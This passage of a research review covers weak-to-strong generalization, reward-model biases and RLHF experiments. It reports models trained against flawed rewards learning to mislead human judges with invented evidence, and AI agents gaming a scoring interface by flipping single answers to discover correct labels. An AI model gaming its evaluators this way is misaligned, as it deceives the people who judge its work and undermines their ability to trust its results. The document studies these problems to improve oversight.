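Burns and colleagues tried to make use of that better information by mixing the student's own verdicts into the labels. The training target for each item becomes

(1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's current verdict, rounded to 0 or 1.

For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own rounded prediction, rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 0.3 chance of being correct and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds up to 1. Ordinary training would pull the student down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student moves up slightly. The rounding threshold shifts so that half of each batch rounds up to 1, which suits datasets with equal numbers of correct and incorrect items.

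With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student agreed with the supervisor less often, mainly because it repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few settings, agreement dropped below the student's accuracy, so the student was right on most of the examples where the two disagreed. Smaller students did slightly worse with this loss than with ordinary training.

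In EleutherAI's replication, a model with half a billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets where there was a gap between the models' scores to recover. The confidence loss beat the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). This is weak support for the confidence loss, but it doesn't really contradict Burns and colleagues, who also saw little benefit in that range of model sizes.

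The extra term contains no information about correctness. It makes the student more confident in the answers it already favours, which helps only if those answers are better than the supervisor's labels. If the student favoured the answers a human labeller would give, it would become more confident in those, whether or not they were correct.

### Same accuracy, different mistakes

Burns and colleagues suspected that their students copied so little because a small language model's errors are hard to imitate. In an appendix, they held the supervisor's accuracy fixed and changed which items it got wrong.

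One set of experiments was designed so that the student could reproduce any supervisor's rule exactly. The experimenters trained simple linear classifiers on a model's internal features for a set of science questions, giving each supervisor only some of the features and the student all of them. The student barely improved on its supervisors. When the experimenters instead trained it on correct labels, randomly flipped until they were only as accurate as the supervisors' labels, the student did substantially better than its labels. They then added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student's accuracy was close to that supervisor's accuracy before the flips. It had filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the calculation with a thousand items would predict.

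Another set of experiments used ordinary fine-tuning on the language tasks. The experimenters started from correct labels and flipped as many as a weak model would have got wrong. They flipped labels at random, on the longest prompts, on the shortest prompts, or on the items where the ceiling model was least confident or most confidently right. The PGR varied greatly between these rules. Students learned the longest-prompt errors, which they could match with a surface shortcut, much faster than a real weak model's errors. With random flips, they often kept improving throughout training.

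In the last experiment, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor trivial to imitate. They added a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's verdict as somebody's opinion and asked the student for its own. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046 (±0.108), a range that easily includes zero. Real supervisors don't write their verdicts into the question, but a student that could predict its supervisor almost perfectly would be in a similar position.

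In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) mathematically analyze linear students trained with squared error. In the simplest case, the student's error is the lowest error it could reach with correct labels plus the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the students trained on their labels have errors of 3 and 6. They also prove that a developer can't tell which case applies from unlabelled data, but can with a limited number of correct labels. All their experiments use synthetic data.

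This theory predicts that a student with more capacity will inherit more of its supervisor's errors, but the largest GPT-4-family students inherited fewer. The most likely explanation is that pre-training and limited fine-tuning matter more than capacity. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses such a case in a simple nonlinear model, where the student learns the easy, task-specific features from its teacher and uses its own pre-training for the hard ones, which the teacher can't capture. It also shows that a student can outperform its teacher just through better regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) observes that earlier theories each give the student some structural advantage, such as capacity, regularisation or early stopping,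 and questions whether the student needs one. None of these theories settles how a much larger model would treat errors it can easily predict.

### When the student resembles its supervisor

A student model may share its supervisor's mistakes only because the same questions are hard for both, and not because it copied them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that helps to distinguish these two explanations.

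They trained 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the language tasks, using supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters, students of 7 to 9 billion, and the confidence loss. Then they looked only at test items that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right. The student had the ability to answer these correctly and did so 71.9% of the time, so it repeated about 28% of the mistakes it could have avoided. This is far from both simulating the supervisor and ignoring its errors. The 71.9% overstates the student's accuracy on the disagreement set as a whole, because it leaves out the items that the ceiling model also got wrong.

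The student also learned something from the supervisor. It was right on 42.2% of the items that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. So a student could do better than the "ceiling", and a PGR of 1 doesn't mean perfect accuracy.

To measure how alike two models are, Goel and colleagues compare how often they give the same answer with how often they would by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

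Two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them (81% both right, 1% both wrong). If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full version uses the models' probabilities and, on multiple-choice questions, distinguishes between different wrong answers.

Students that started out more similar to their supervisors gained less from training, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of that correlation reflects differences in accuracy between supervisor and student. It weakens to −0.35 after controlling for those differences, but is still significant. Goel and colleagues say they haven't established causation, since nobody has a clean way to make one model less similar to another without also making it worse.

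Similarity between models also distorts judging. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% against 41%. A judge that shares a model's misconception is likely to mark the resulting errors correct, and if developers then train a third model on those verdicts, the training labels will contain the misconception.

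The problem may be growing. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Larger students in the GPT-4 family agreed less with their supervisors' errors, but those supervisors were tiny. When a strong model supervises a slightly stronger one, the student is more likely to make the same mistakes even before training.

### Recoveries close to 100%

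Several later methods recover almost the whole gap, mostly by dealing with the bad labels. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) train a classifier to identify questions the student can probably answer, and use the student's own answers for those. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) finds that discarding wrong labels in maths can lower the quality of the remaining questions and so hurt the student on hard ones. Its two-stage method improves both labels and questions, and reaches a PGR of up to 100% on some models.

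Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network to read the supervisor's activations and predict whether each label is correct. They keep only the labels it rates most likely to be correct. On general-knowledge questions, 98% of the labels they kept were right, and a 14-billion-parameter student trained on them reached 87.1%, about the same as the 87.0% it reached when trained on correct labels. But the network had learned to recognize correct labels from a related benchmark with an answer key. Filtering had also removed almost the entire disagreement set, so the result is weak evidence about what a student does with its supervisor's errors.

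Their results also show a weakness in PGR. The supervisor scored 52.6%, and the student scored 79.4% before any fine-tuning. The PGR formula therefore gives the student (79.4 − 52.6) / (87.0 − 52.6) = 0.78 before it has learned anything from the supervisor. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this by measuring recovery from the student's starting point. That starting point also matters in the original experiments, where some chess students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning.

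In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to predict which of two chat responses was preferred, and the original experiments had done worst on this kind of data. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

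One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, explicitly models the supervisor's mistakes. It estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each item from features such as the supervisor's confidence and how consistent the untrained student's preference is across prompt wordings. It then combines the supervisor's label with the student's initial preference. Suppose the student gives response B an 80% chance of being better, and the supervisor picks A but is right only 60% of the time on such items. By Bayes' rule, B still has a 73% chance. The method uses its model of the evaluator to discount the evaluator's errors, so a critic can learn how an evaluator errs without repeating those errors.

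It is harder to say how far to trust the 0.97, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and exploited this, in some cases by changing one answer at a time to find out its correct label. The best method did generalise to new maths and coding datasets. But when the researchers tried the error-modelling method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training data, it gained only half a percentage point, which was within the noise. They attribute this to the untrained model's preferences, which were too weak to correct many labels, and suspect they could have elicited better ones.

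### Are human mistakes easy to copy?

Almost all of this evidence concerns errors made by small language models. The outcome for a critic trained on human verdicts depends on whether people's mistakes are more like random flips or the longest-prompt rule.

Burns and colleagues worry that strong models may find human mistakes easy to imitate. Their student models were not pre-trained to predict a small model's answers, but every large language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including its mistakes. According to EleutherAI, the students were protected because the supervisor's flawed rule was unfamiliar to them. That protection may not extend to popular misconceptions, which are familiar to models from pre-training.

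There is some evidence that models can learn people's errors. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, trained language models on synthetic examples of reasoning errors. The models got better at predicting the wrong answer a pupil with a particular misconception would give, and at inferring the misconception behind a wrong answer.

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied people's wrong answers to puzzles that involve inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They wrote each correct rule as a short program, showed it to a language model together with a person's wrong answer, and asked for small edits that would produce that answer. This worked for 49% of the wrong attempts left after filtering out trivial ones. The edited programs were usually shorter than the originals, which the method's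 bias towards short programs does not fully explain. This suggests that people often settle on a simplified version of the right rule.

That is limited evidence that about half of the errors are systematic. The language model saw each wrong answer before explaining it, so LeGris and colleagues did not test whether anyone could have predicted the error. For more than three quarters of the errors they could explain, the program failed on every example the person had been shown, so it is doubtful that the person was following the program's rule.

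People surely make both random and predictable mistakes. Predictable mistakes are more dangerous for a critic, and Burns and colleagues probably underestimated them by using small models as supervisors. For a more direct check, they suggested having third graders label the data for the strongest available model.

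## Reward models tested on pairs where presentation and correctness conflict

Paid annotators predictably miss more errors in text that sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, in some cases with a hidden instruction to sound cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers, who were asked to look facts up, then marked the responses that contained factual errors. The researchers marked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates.

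| Hidden instruction | Responses with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers had the order backwards, finding the most errors in the cautious responses, where the researchers found the fewest. The researchers may have found fewer there because those responses were shorter and made fewer claims. In the authoritative responses, the crowdworkers reported errors at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate. Each of the researchers' figures comes from only about 60 responses, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

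If crowdworkers miss nine in ten errors in confident text, most of their labels for text containing those errors are wrong. A critic would then fit the labels best by approving the text, even if it could detect the errors.

Developers usually train on overall preferences, which reflect factual accuracy even less directly. When a separate group of crowdworkers rated overall quality from 1 to 5, a factual error lowered the rating much less than a refusal to answer did. Perceived assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that the causal direction is unclear, since good responses may sound more assertive. They also didn't train a reward model on these labels, so their study doesn't show how much of the bias a critic would learn.

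### Wrong scores from mostly correct labels

A reward model can also favour the wrong response when nearly all its labels are right. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 tests for *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. In each test, they trained a reward model on one set of instructions and responses and tested it on another. ChatGPT wrote many of the examples. An undergraduate who checked samples from seven of the datasets agreed with about 94% of the labels.

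The reward models, built on Meta's LLaMA, did well when the subject changed. One trained on Python problems picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. They did much worse on tests that separated following an instruction from sounding like a typical person on the internet. In a simplified example, the user asks the model to name an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions that a reply in capitals would earn $100. On tests like this, reward models trained on ordinary instructions often gave the higher score to the reply that broke the instruction. They also favoured common misconceptions and reasoning errors typical of people.

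Clymer and colleagues compared the reward models with a rule that needs no labels and picks the response with the lower perplexity, meaning the one whose tokens the pre-trained model gives higher probability on average. Across the tests, the largest reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of examples and with the correct label on 66%.

Annotators' mistakes are a poor explanation for this, because the training examples were ordinary instructions with mostly correct labels. The feedback was close to perfect, as Theorem 5.2 assumes, yet training often produced a rule that failed elsewhere. A reward model's design doesn't favour unsurprising text either, because its scoring layer starts out random and training on reversed labels would reverse its scores.

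The reward models may have learned low perplexity as a shortcut, since the better response in the training data was usually also the less surprising one. But the shortcut's accuracy on the training data only weakly predicted how closely the models' later mistakes matched the shortcut's (r = 0.2). Clymer and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning picks up whatever features are most prominent after pre-training, such as an agreeable persona, though they call their evidence weak. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) uses controlled training experiments to make a related argument about values.

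Larger models did no better on the tests designed to expose these mistakes, and their errors overlapped more with the low-perplexity rule's errors. In the weak-to-strong experiments, by contrast, larger students repeated fewer of a small model's errors. Unlike common human writing habits, those errors were probably rare in the students' pre-training data.

A reward model with this fault imitates people in general, regardless of who labelled its training data, so retraining it on a different annotator's mistakes would probably leave much of the fault in place.

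### Hedged correct answers against confident wrong ones

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them recent and strong, on questions with known answers. They presented each answer either directly or after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Writing C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and U for expressed uncertainty, they expect an unbiased reward model that is capable of the task to satisfy

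r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I).

Some violations of this ordering are weak evidence of whether a reward model tracks correctness. C and C+U are both correct, so the gap between their scores reflects only how much the model rewards directness. I and I+U are both wrong, so a model that scores I higher rewards overconfidence but does not prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. Comparing C+U with I+U does test correctness, but both answers are hedged in the same way, so presentation does not conflict with correctness.

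When a reward model scores I above C+U, it prefers a wrong but direct answer to a correct but hedged one. This could happen because the model can't identify the correct answer even without hedging, so Fein and colleagues also measured how often C beats I when both are direct. The penalty for hedging is the drop in accuracy from C versus I to C+U versus I.

The penalty averaged 22.6 percentage points. This figure appears as a percentage in the paper's text, but the table of individual models uses points. The last two columns below show how often a hedged correct answer beat a direct incorrect one on GSM8K-MC, a multiple-choice set of school maths problems.

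| Reward model | Penalty (points) | Penalty after repair | Hedged correct answer wins, maths | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 9.4 | −3.6 | 32.0% | 50.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 25.4% | 58.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 47.1% | 78.1% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 35.1% | 68.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 26.5% | 68.1% |

On these maths problems, all five models scored the direct wrong answer above the hedged correct one more than half the time. Across four datasets, the hedged correct answer scored higher less than half the time in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. DeBERTa's small penalty is not evidence of robustness, because it was close to chance in a related maths test even with direct answers.

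The repair takes little work. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's final-layer activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference as a direction p of length 1. They then removed that direction from every activation h before the model computed its score:

h′ = h − (p · h) p.

The repair brought the penalty close to zero in all the recent models, while their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The repaired models still tended to score a direct answer above a hedged one when they had ranked the underlying answers correctly, and in most cases scored the hedged answer higher when they had not. The recent models therefore had usable information about correctness, but tone had outweighed it in their scores.

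Removing a single direction has a large effect, so the hedging penalty looks like a surface shortcut. A critic would learn the same shortcut from an evaluator who always marks hedged answers down, because copying that evaluator requires nothing more complicated. The repair therefore can't show whether a critic learned the penalty from an annotator or in some other way.

Agreement with the user was harder to remove. When Fein and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that a reward model otherwise got right, the five models favoured the suggested answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement also reduced useful agreement with correct suggestions or caused other problems. Here the score depends on what a particular user believes, which is closer to simulating a person than penalising a stock phrase. But the same result could occur if the models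 simply favour any answer that appears in the prompt.

### Swapped labels and the pull of length

In the example of a thousand items, random labelling errors made the best predictor less confident but did not change its ranking. An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that such errors do more harm in practice.

Wu first showed that people often accept a switched preference label as their own. Fifty participants chose between pairs of chatbot responses, and on some trials the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants didn't object in 91% of these trials, and many explained why "their" choice was better.

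Wu then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs from a public set of about 160,000 human comparisons, and trained reward models on the resulting data. The models' agreement with the unaltered test labels fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of training labels swapped, and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped. Over the same range, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29.

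A likely reason is that random swaps weaken every cue but leave the easy ones easier to learn. Suppose annotators choose the more accurate response in 70% of pairs and the longer one in 60%. Swapping 30% of the labels turns these figures into

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% and 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%.

Both cues keep 40% of their original advantage over chance, so with unlimited data the critic could still weight them correctly relative to each other. With limited data, it may still learn a weak cue that depends only on the response's length but fail to learn one that requires understanding the response.

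The Pearson correlation with length, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, is 0.16 with clean labels and 0.15 with half of them swapped. Wu also reports a larger rise, from 0.16 to 0.39, but the 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which compares only rank orders. Still, randomly swapping half the labels leaves no systematic preference for length in them, so any tendency to rank by length must come from the pre-trained network, the training procedure or chance.

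Which labels are wrong also matters. Wu again swapped 30% of the pairs, this time choosing those with the smallest score gaps, and nearly destroyed the reward signal. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps did much less damage. But all the test labels are human preferences, so the experiment directly measures how well a reward model predicts approval, not correctness.

Fein and colleagues provide better evidence that training data can determine the direction of a length bias. They compared incorrect maths solutions with correct ones of about the same length, and then with correct ones more than twice as long. The older DeBERTa model picked the correct solution 49.5% of the time when the lengths were similar and 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was longer. AllenAI-Llama-8B, whose developers had curated its training data to avoid a preference for length, fell from 81.2% to 56.2%.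 The curation seems to have taught the newer model a bias against long solutions.

### RM-Bench

A general benchmark can miss these faults. On *RewardBench 2* (2025), a widely used test, the best reward models have the most trouble with factuality, maths and precise instructions. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that the test has 1,865 cases, and that in most of them a critic must pick one good response over three bad ones. Skywork-Llama-8B scored 89.4% on RewardBench 2 in Fein and colleagues' tests and led the benchmark's public ranking, but it still lost 27 points when a correct answer came with a hedge.

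*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a test that varies style and correctness separately. GPT-4o wrote most of the responses, both correct and incorrect, so a critic can't succeed by recognising the stronger model. For chat questions, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into correct answers. For maths and code, they sampled many attempts and used answer keys or test programs to pick one correct and one incorrect. The test also includes safety questions, where the better response is sometimes a refusal.

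Each response comes in three styles: a short summary, a detailed plain-text version, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. Every version of the better response is compared with every version of the worse one, which gives nine comparisons per question. The two responses have the same style in the three "normal" comparisons. The better response has the more elaborate style in the three "easy" comparisons, and the worse response has it in the three "hard" ones.

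The first three rows below show what some idealised critics would score, and the others show actual results from 2024.

| Critic | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows correctness | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the more elaborate style | 100% | about 50% | 0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
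| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model, an earlier relative of the ones Fein and colleagues tested, had the best overall score among nearly 40 models. It chose the better response in three quarters of the normal comparisons, so it plainly had some ability to tell which response was better. On hard comparisons, its accuracy fell to 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code, well below chance.

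In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct statement that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". Adding an empty clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the end of the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

The hard score can be misleading on its own. SOLAR had the highest hard score among the 20 models in the published ranking, but it did worse on easy comparisons than on normal ones, so it apparently favoured plainer responses. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes that a reward model that judges content should score highly on all three sets.

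Scoring correctness separately didn't solve the problem. Nemotron-340B-Reward gives one score for correctness and another for verbosity, but its correctness scores clearly separated good responses from bad ones only on safety questions. In maths and code, the scores for good and bad responses overlapped heavily.

RM-Bench may not fully separate style from substance, because a short summary of a good answer may leave out something useful. Frick and colleagues also object to tests with deliberately inserted errors, because such errors may not resemble the ones models make naturally. This objection applies to RM-Bench's chat questions but not to its maths and code questions, where scores were lowest.

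### Newer critics and the votes of actual users

Scores have improved a good deal since 2024. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported 87.1% overall for a critic that writes out its reasons before giving a verdict. The overall score averages the easy, normal and hard scores, so the critic must have been right on at least 61% of hard comparisons, even if it was perfect on the other two sets. In November, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) reported 76.1% in *RightDiff* for a smaller critic that lists the differences between two responses and sorts them into important and superficial ones. They call their result state of the art, although the earlier figure is higher.

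Wang and colleagues also show that a critic can reach the right verdict for superficial reasons. A user asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. One response exceeded the limit and left out the name. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, chose the other response, as the human expert had. But o3 checked the lengths and identified the missing name, while o3-mini gave credit for emojis and for a heading that promised to keep under 100 characters. The same heading might well have misled o3-mini if the promise had been false.

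One training method rewards a critic only when its verdict matches the human label, and the reward is larger the more closely the critic's reasons match the human's. This added 3 percentage points on RM-Bench over training on verdicts alone. The critic still learns to imitate people, but a specific reason such as "this exceeds the limit" contains more information about correctness than a preference alone.

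RM-Bench has labels for correctness but no votes from the people whose preferences a reward model is supposed to predict. A model could therefore get a low hard score by copying human taste accurately or by exaggerating it. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. It selected pairs from a large set of human votes in which the vote conflicted with style, and five open reward models predicted the vote only 20% to 51% of the time. This selection makes the models look worse than they are, because even a good model of the average voter would miss votes that went against the usual taste.

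They then edited the reward models' final scoring layers, without retraining, to reduce the influence of features such as length and confidence. For one model, RM-Mistral-7B, agreement with the voters rose from 20.3% to 56.1%, and accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench rose from 44.6% to 55.4%. The starting scores they report are about 10 points or more above the original RM-Bench figures for the two models that appear in both, so the improvement is more informative than the scores themselves. The gains in both agreement and accuracy are hard to explain if the model had been copying the voters' preferences faithfully.

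## Reading-comprehension answers trained to please a reward model

RM-Bench and similar benchmarks test reward models on fixed responses. A model that trains against a reward model can keep changing its responses until they score well, so a reward model that predicts approval rather than correctness may teach it to persuade people without being right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported this outcome in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A re-examination later found that the reward models in the paper's main task had never received the text they needed to tell right answers from wrong ones.

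### The original experiment

The main task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Each question came with two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Three to five readers with no time limit had decided which was right. The model had to pick an option and argue for it. A second task used APPS, a set of hard programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, an average of 34.

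For QuALITY, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on this kind of answer and argument, and another on general votes from Chatbot Arena. APPS had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues watched how people check programs. Their judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 for any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

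People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For QuALITY, 35 freelancers had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. For APPS, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Correct verdicts earned higher pay.

| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Judges' overall error rate, before → after |
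|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The abstract gives the increase in false acceptances as 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS, but these figures are percentage points. The relative increase was about 60% on both tasks. Each rate comes from roughly 100 questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

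After the answers were trained to please a reward model, the QuALITY judges accepted about two thirds of the wrong ones. When that share is above one half, a critic trained on the judges' verdicts would do best to copy their mistakes.

The judges worked as hard after training as before. They used their full three minutes on QuALITY both times and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. But the wrong answers had become harder to fault. Before training, the evidence the model invented was sometimes irrelevant, and some of its arguments switched sides halfway through. After training, the invented evidence supported the chosen answer. In one programming case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but its clear layout made the bug easy to find.

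Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and false acceptances rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the added persuasiveness.

### A story cut to 482 tokens

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on this work. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), reproduced the basic pattern on QuALITY with the general reward model. Reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered "B" to 88.5% of questions.

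A likely cause was in the code, which cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, although the model could take in 4,096. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that the shortened one lacked information needed to settle the answer for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. GPT-4o makes mistakes, but it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full text.

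The reward models received the question, the two options, and the answering model's answer and argument, but not the passage. A table in the original paper's appendix lists the reward models' inputs without the passage, though Chandna and colleagues write that the paper doesn't mention this. The same table also leaves the passage out of the answering model's inputs, so a reader could easily have assumed that both kinds of model received it.

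### With the passage restored

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the answering model and the general reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and prompted it to reason in writing before choosing an answer (chain-of-thought prompting). The new prompts also instructed the reward model to judge correctness and to distrust quotations that didn't match the passage. In another run, they kept this model and these prompts but removed the passage again.

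| Set-up | Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and prompts, text missing | rises | about 52% → 50% |
| Newer model and prompts, text missing | rises | stays close to chance |
| Newer model and prompts, full text | rises | 49% → 72% |

The last two rows show that the missing text mattered a great deal for accuracy. It is less clear whether the missing text caused the reward hacking, which Chandna and colleagues define as reward rising while accuracy falls. That pattern had already disappeared in the second row, where the text was still missing, so the newer model or the new prompts must have removed it. The researchers didn't test which. Their summary attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but this comparison doesn't support so strong a claim.

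Their definition may also be too narrow. If reward rises while accuracy stays close to chance, the model is still learning to get higher scores from the critic without getting more answers right, which is close to what Wen and colleagues originally reported. By this broader definition, the problem persisted until the text was restored.

The re-examination also covers only one of the two QuALITY reward models, because each run took eight high-end processors about three days. It has no human judges either. The repaired model still got 28% of questions wrong, and an increase in accuracy can't rule out that it also became better at arguing for those wrong answers.

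Chandna and colleagues did little work on APPS. They found that the code cut off 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. But they didn't retrain a model on this task, and they say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The APPS result is therefore the stronger evidence that training can make wrong work more convincing, though it is weaker evidence about learned critics because its reward was a fixed rule based on two tests.

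### Can a hurried evaluator read the passage either?

Chandna and colleagues published their criticism alongside a reply from the original researchers, Wen and colleagues, who say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because a person with limited time can't check a long article either. They add that training software often truncates long inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They neither prompted the model to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded it for doing so, and they still call the deception unintended, though they accept that people may draw the line between intended and unintended deception differently.

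It is fair to point out that the judges were rushed. They had three minutes, and a 5,000-token passage takes perhaps 15 minutes to read. Even before the model was trained against a reward model, they misjudged 41% to 43% of its answers, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing.

But a hurried judge can still check a quotation against the passage, which the reward model couldn't see. The reply cites earlier debate experiments in which the judges also lacked the full passage, but those judges had a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine. Time pressure on judges also doesn't explain why the answering model received only the opening of each passage. That makes it hard to accept the original description of the training as a "standard RLHF pipeline". The human results still show that a model trained against a critic with no access to the passage became better at misleading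 people who had access.

### What a critic can learn without the evidence

A critic that can't see the passage can learn to reward persuasion even when every training label is right. Suppose half the training arguments defend the correct answer and half defend the wrong one. Correct answers are easier to defend, so 70% of the arguments for them are strong, compared with 30% of the arguments for wrong answers. If the critic has no other clue to the answer, the most accurate scores it can give are 0.7 for every strong argument and 0.3 for every weak one.

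A model training against this critic starts by guessing the answers, and half its arguments are strong, so its average reward is 0.5. It then learns to write a strong argument every time, which raises its reward to 0.7. It is still guessing, so its accuracy stays at 50%. More labels or more careful annotators wouldn't help, because nothing in the critic's input distinguishes a strong argument for the right answer from an equally strong argument for the wrong answer.

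A critic without the passage can't track the truth or simulate an evaluator who has read it, so it has to rely on surface shortcuts. The QuALITY experiment therefore provides little evidence about which kind of critic training would produce if the critic had the passage. If the evaluator also lacks the passage, judging an argument by how it sounds simulates that evaluator well. Wen and colleagues suggest in their reply that hurried people are nearly in this situation.

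Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had almost perfectly detected a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their models. One possible explanation is that a model can become more persuasive without representing its answers as wrong. This may apply on QuALITY, where the answering model was missing passage text and so usually had no way to tell whether its answers were wrong.

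Giving the critic the source text isn't always enough. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) trained models with a reward for answers that the source passages support. The reward reached 98.9, close to its maximum, while agreement with reference answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6. The models had learned to copy more from the passages and shorten their answers from 74 words to 14. A copied sentence is supported by the source even when it doesn't answer the question.

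### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

The evidence can also be missing on the evaluator's side. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse a case where the critic can read a full record of events, s, but the person who supplies its labels sees only an observation, o. The person forms a belief B(s′ | o) about which events s′ might have led to that observation, and judges the work by its expected value under that belief:

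G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′), summed over all possible s′.

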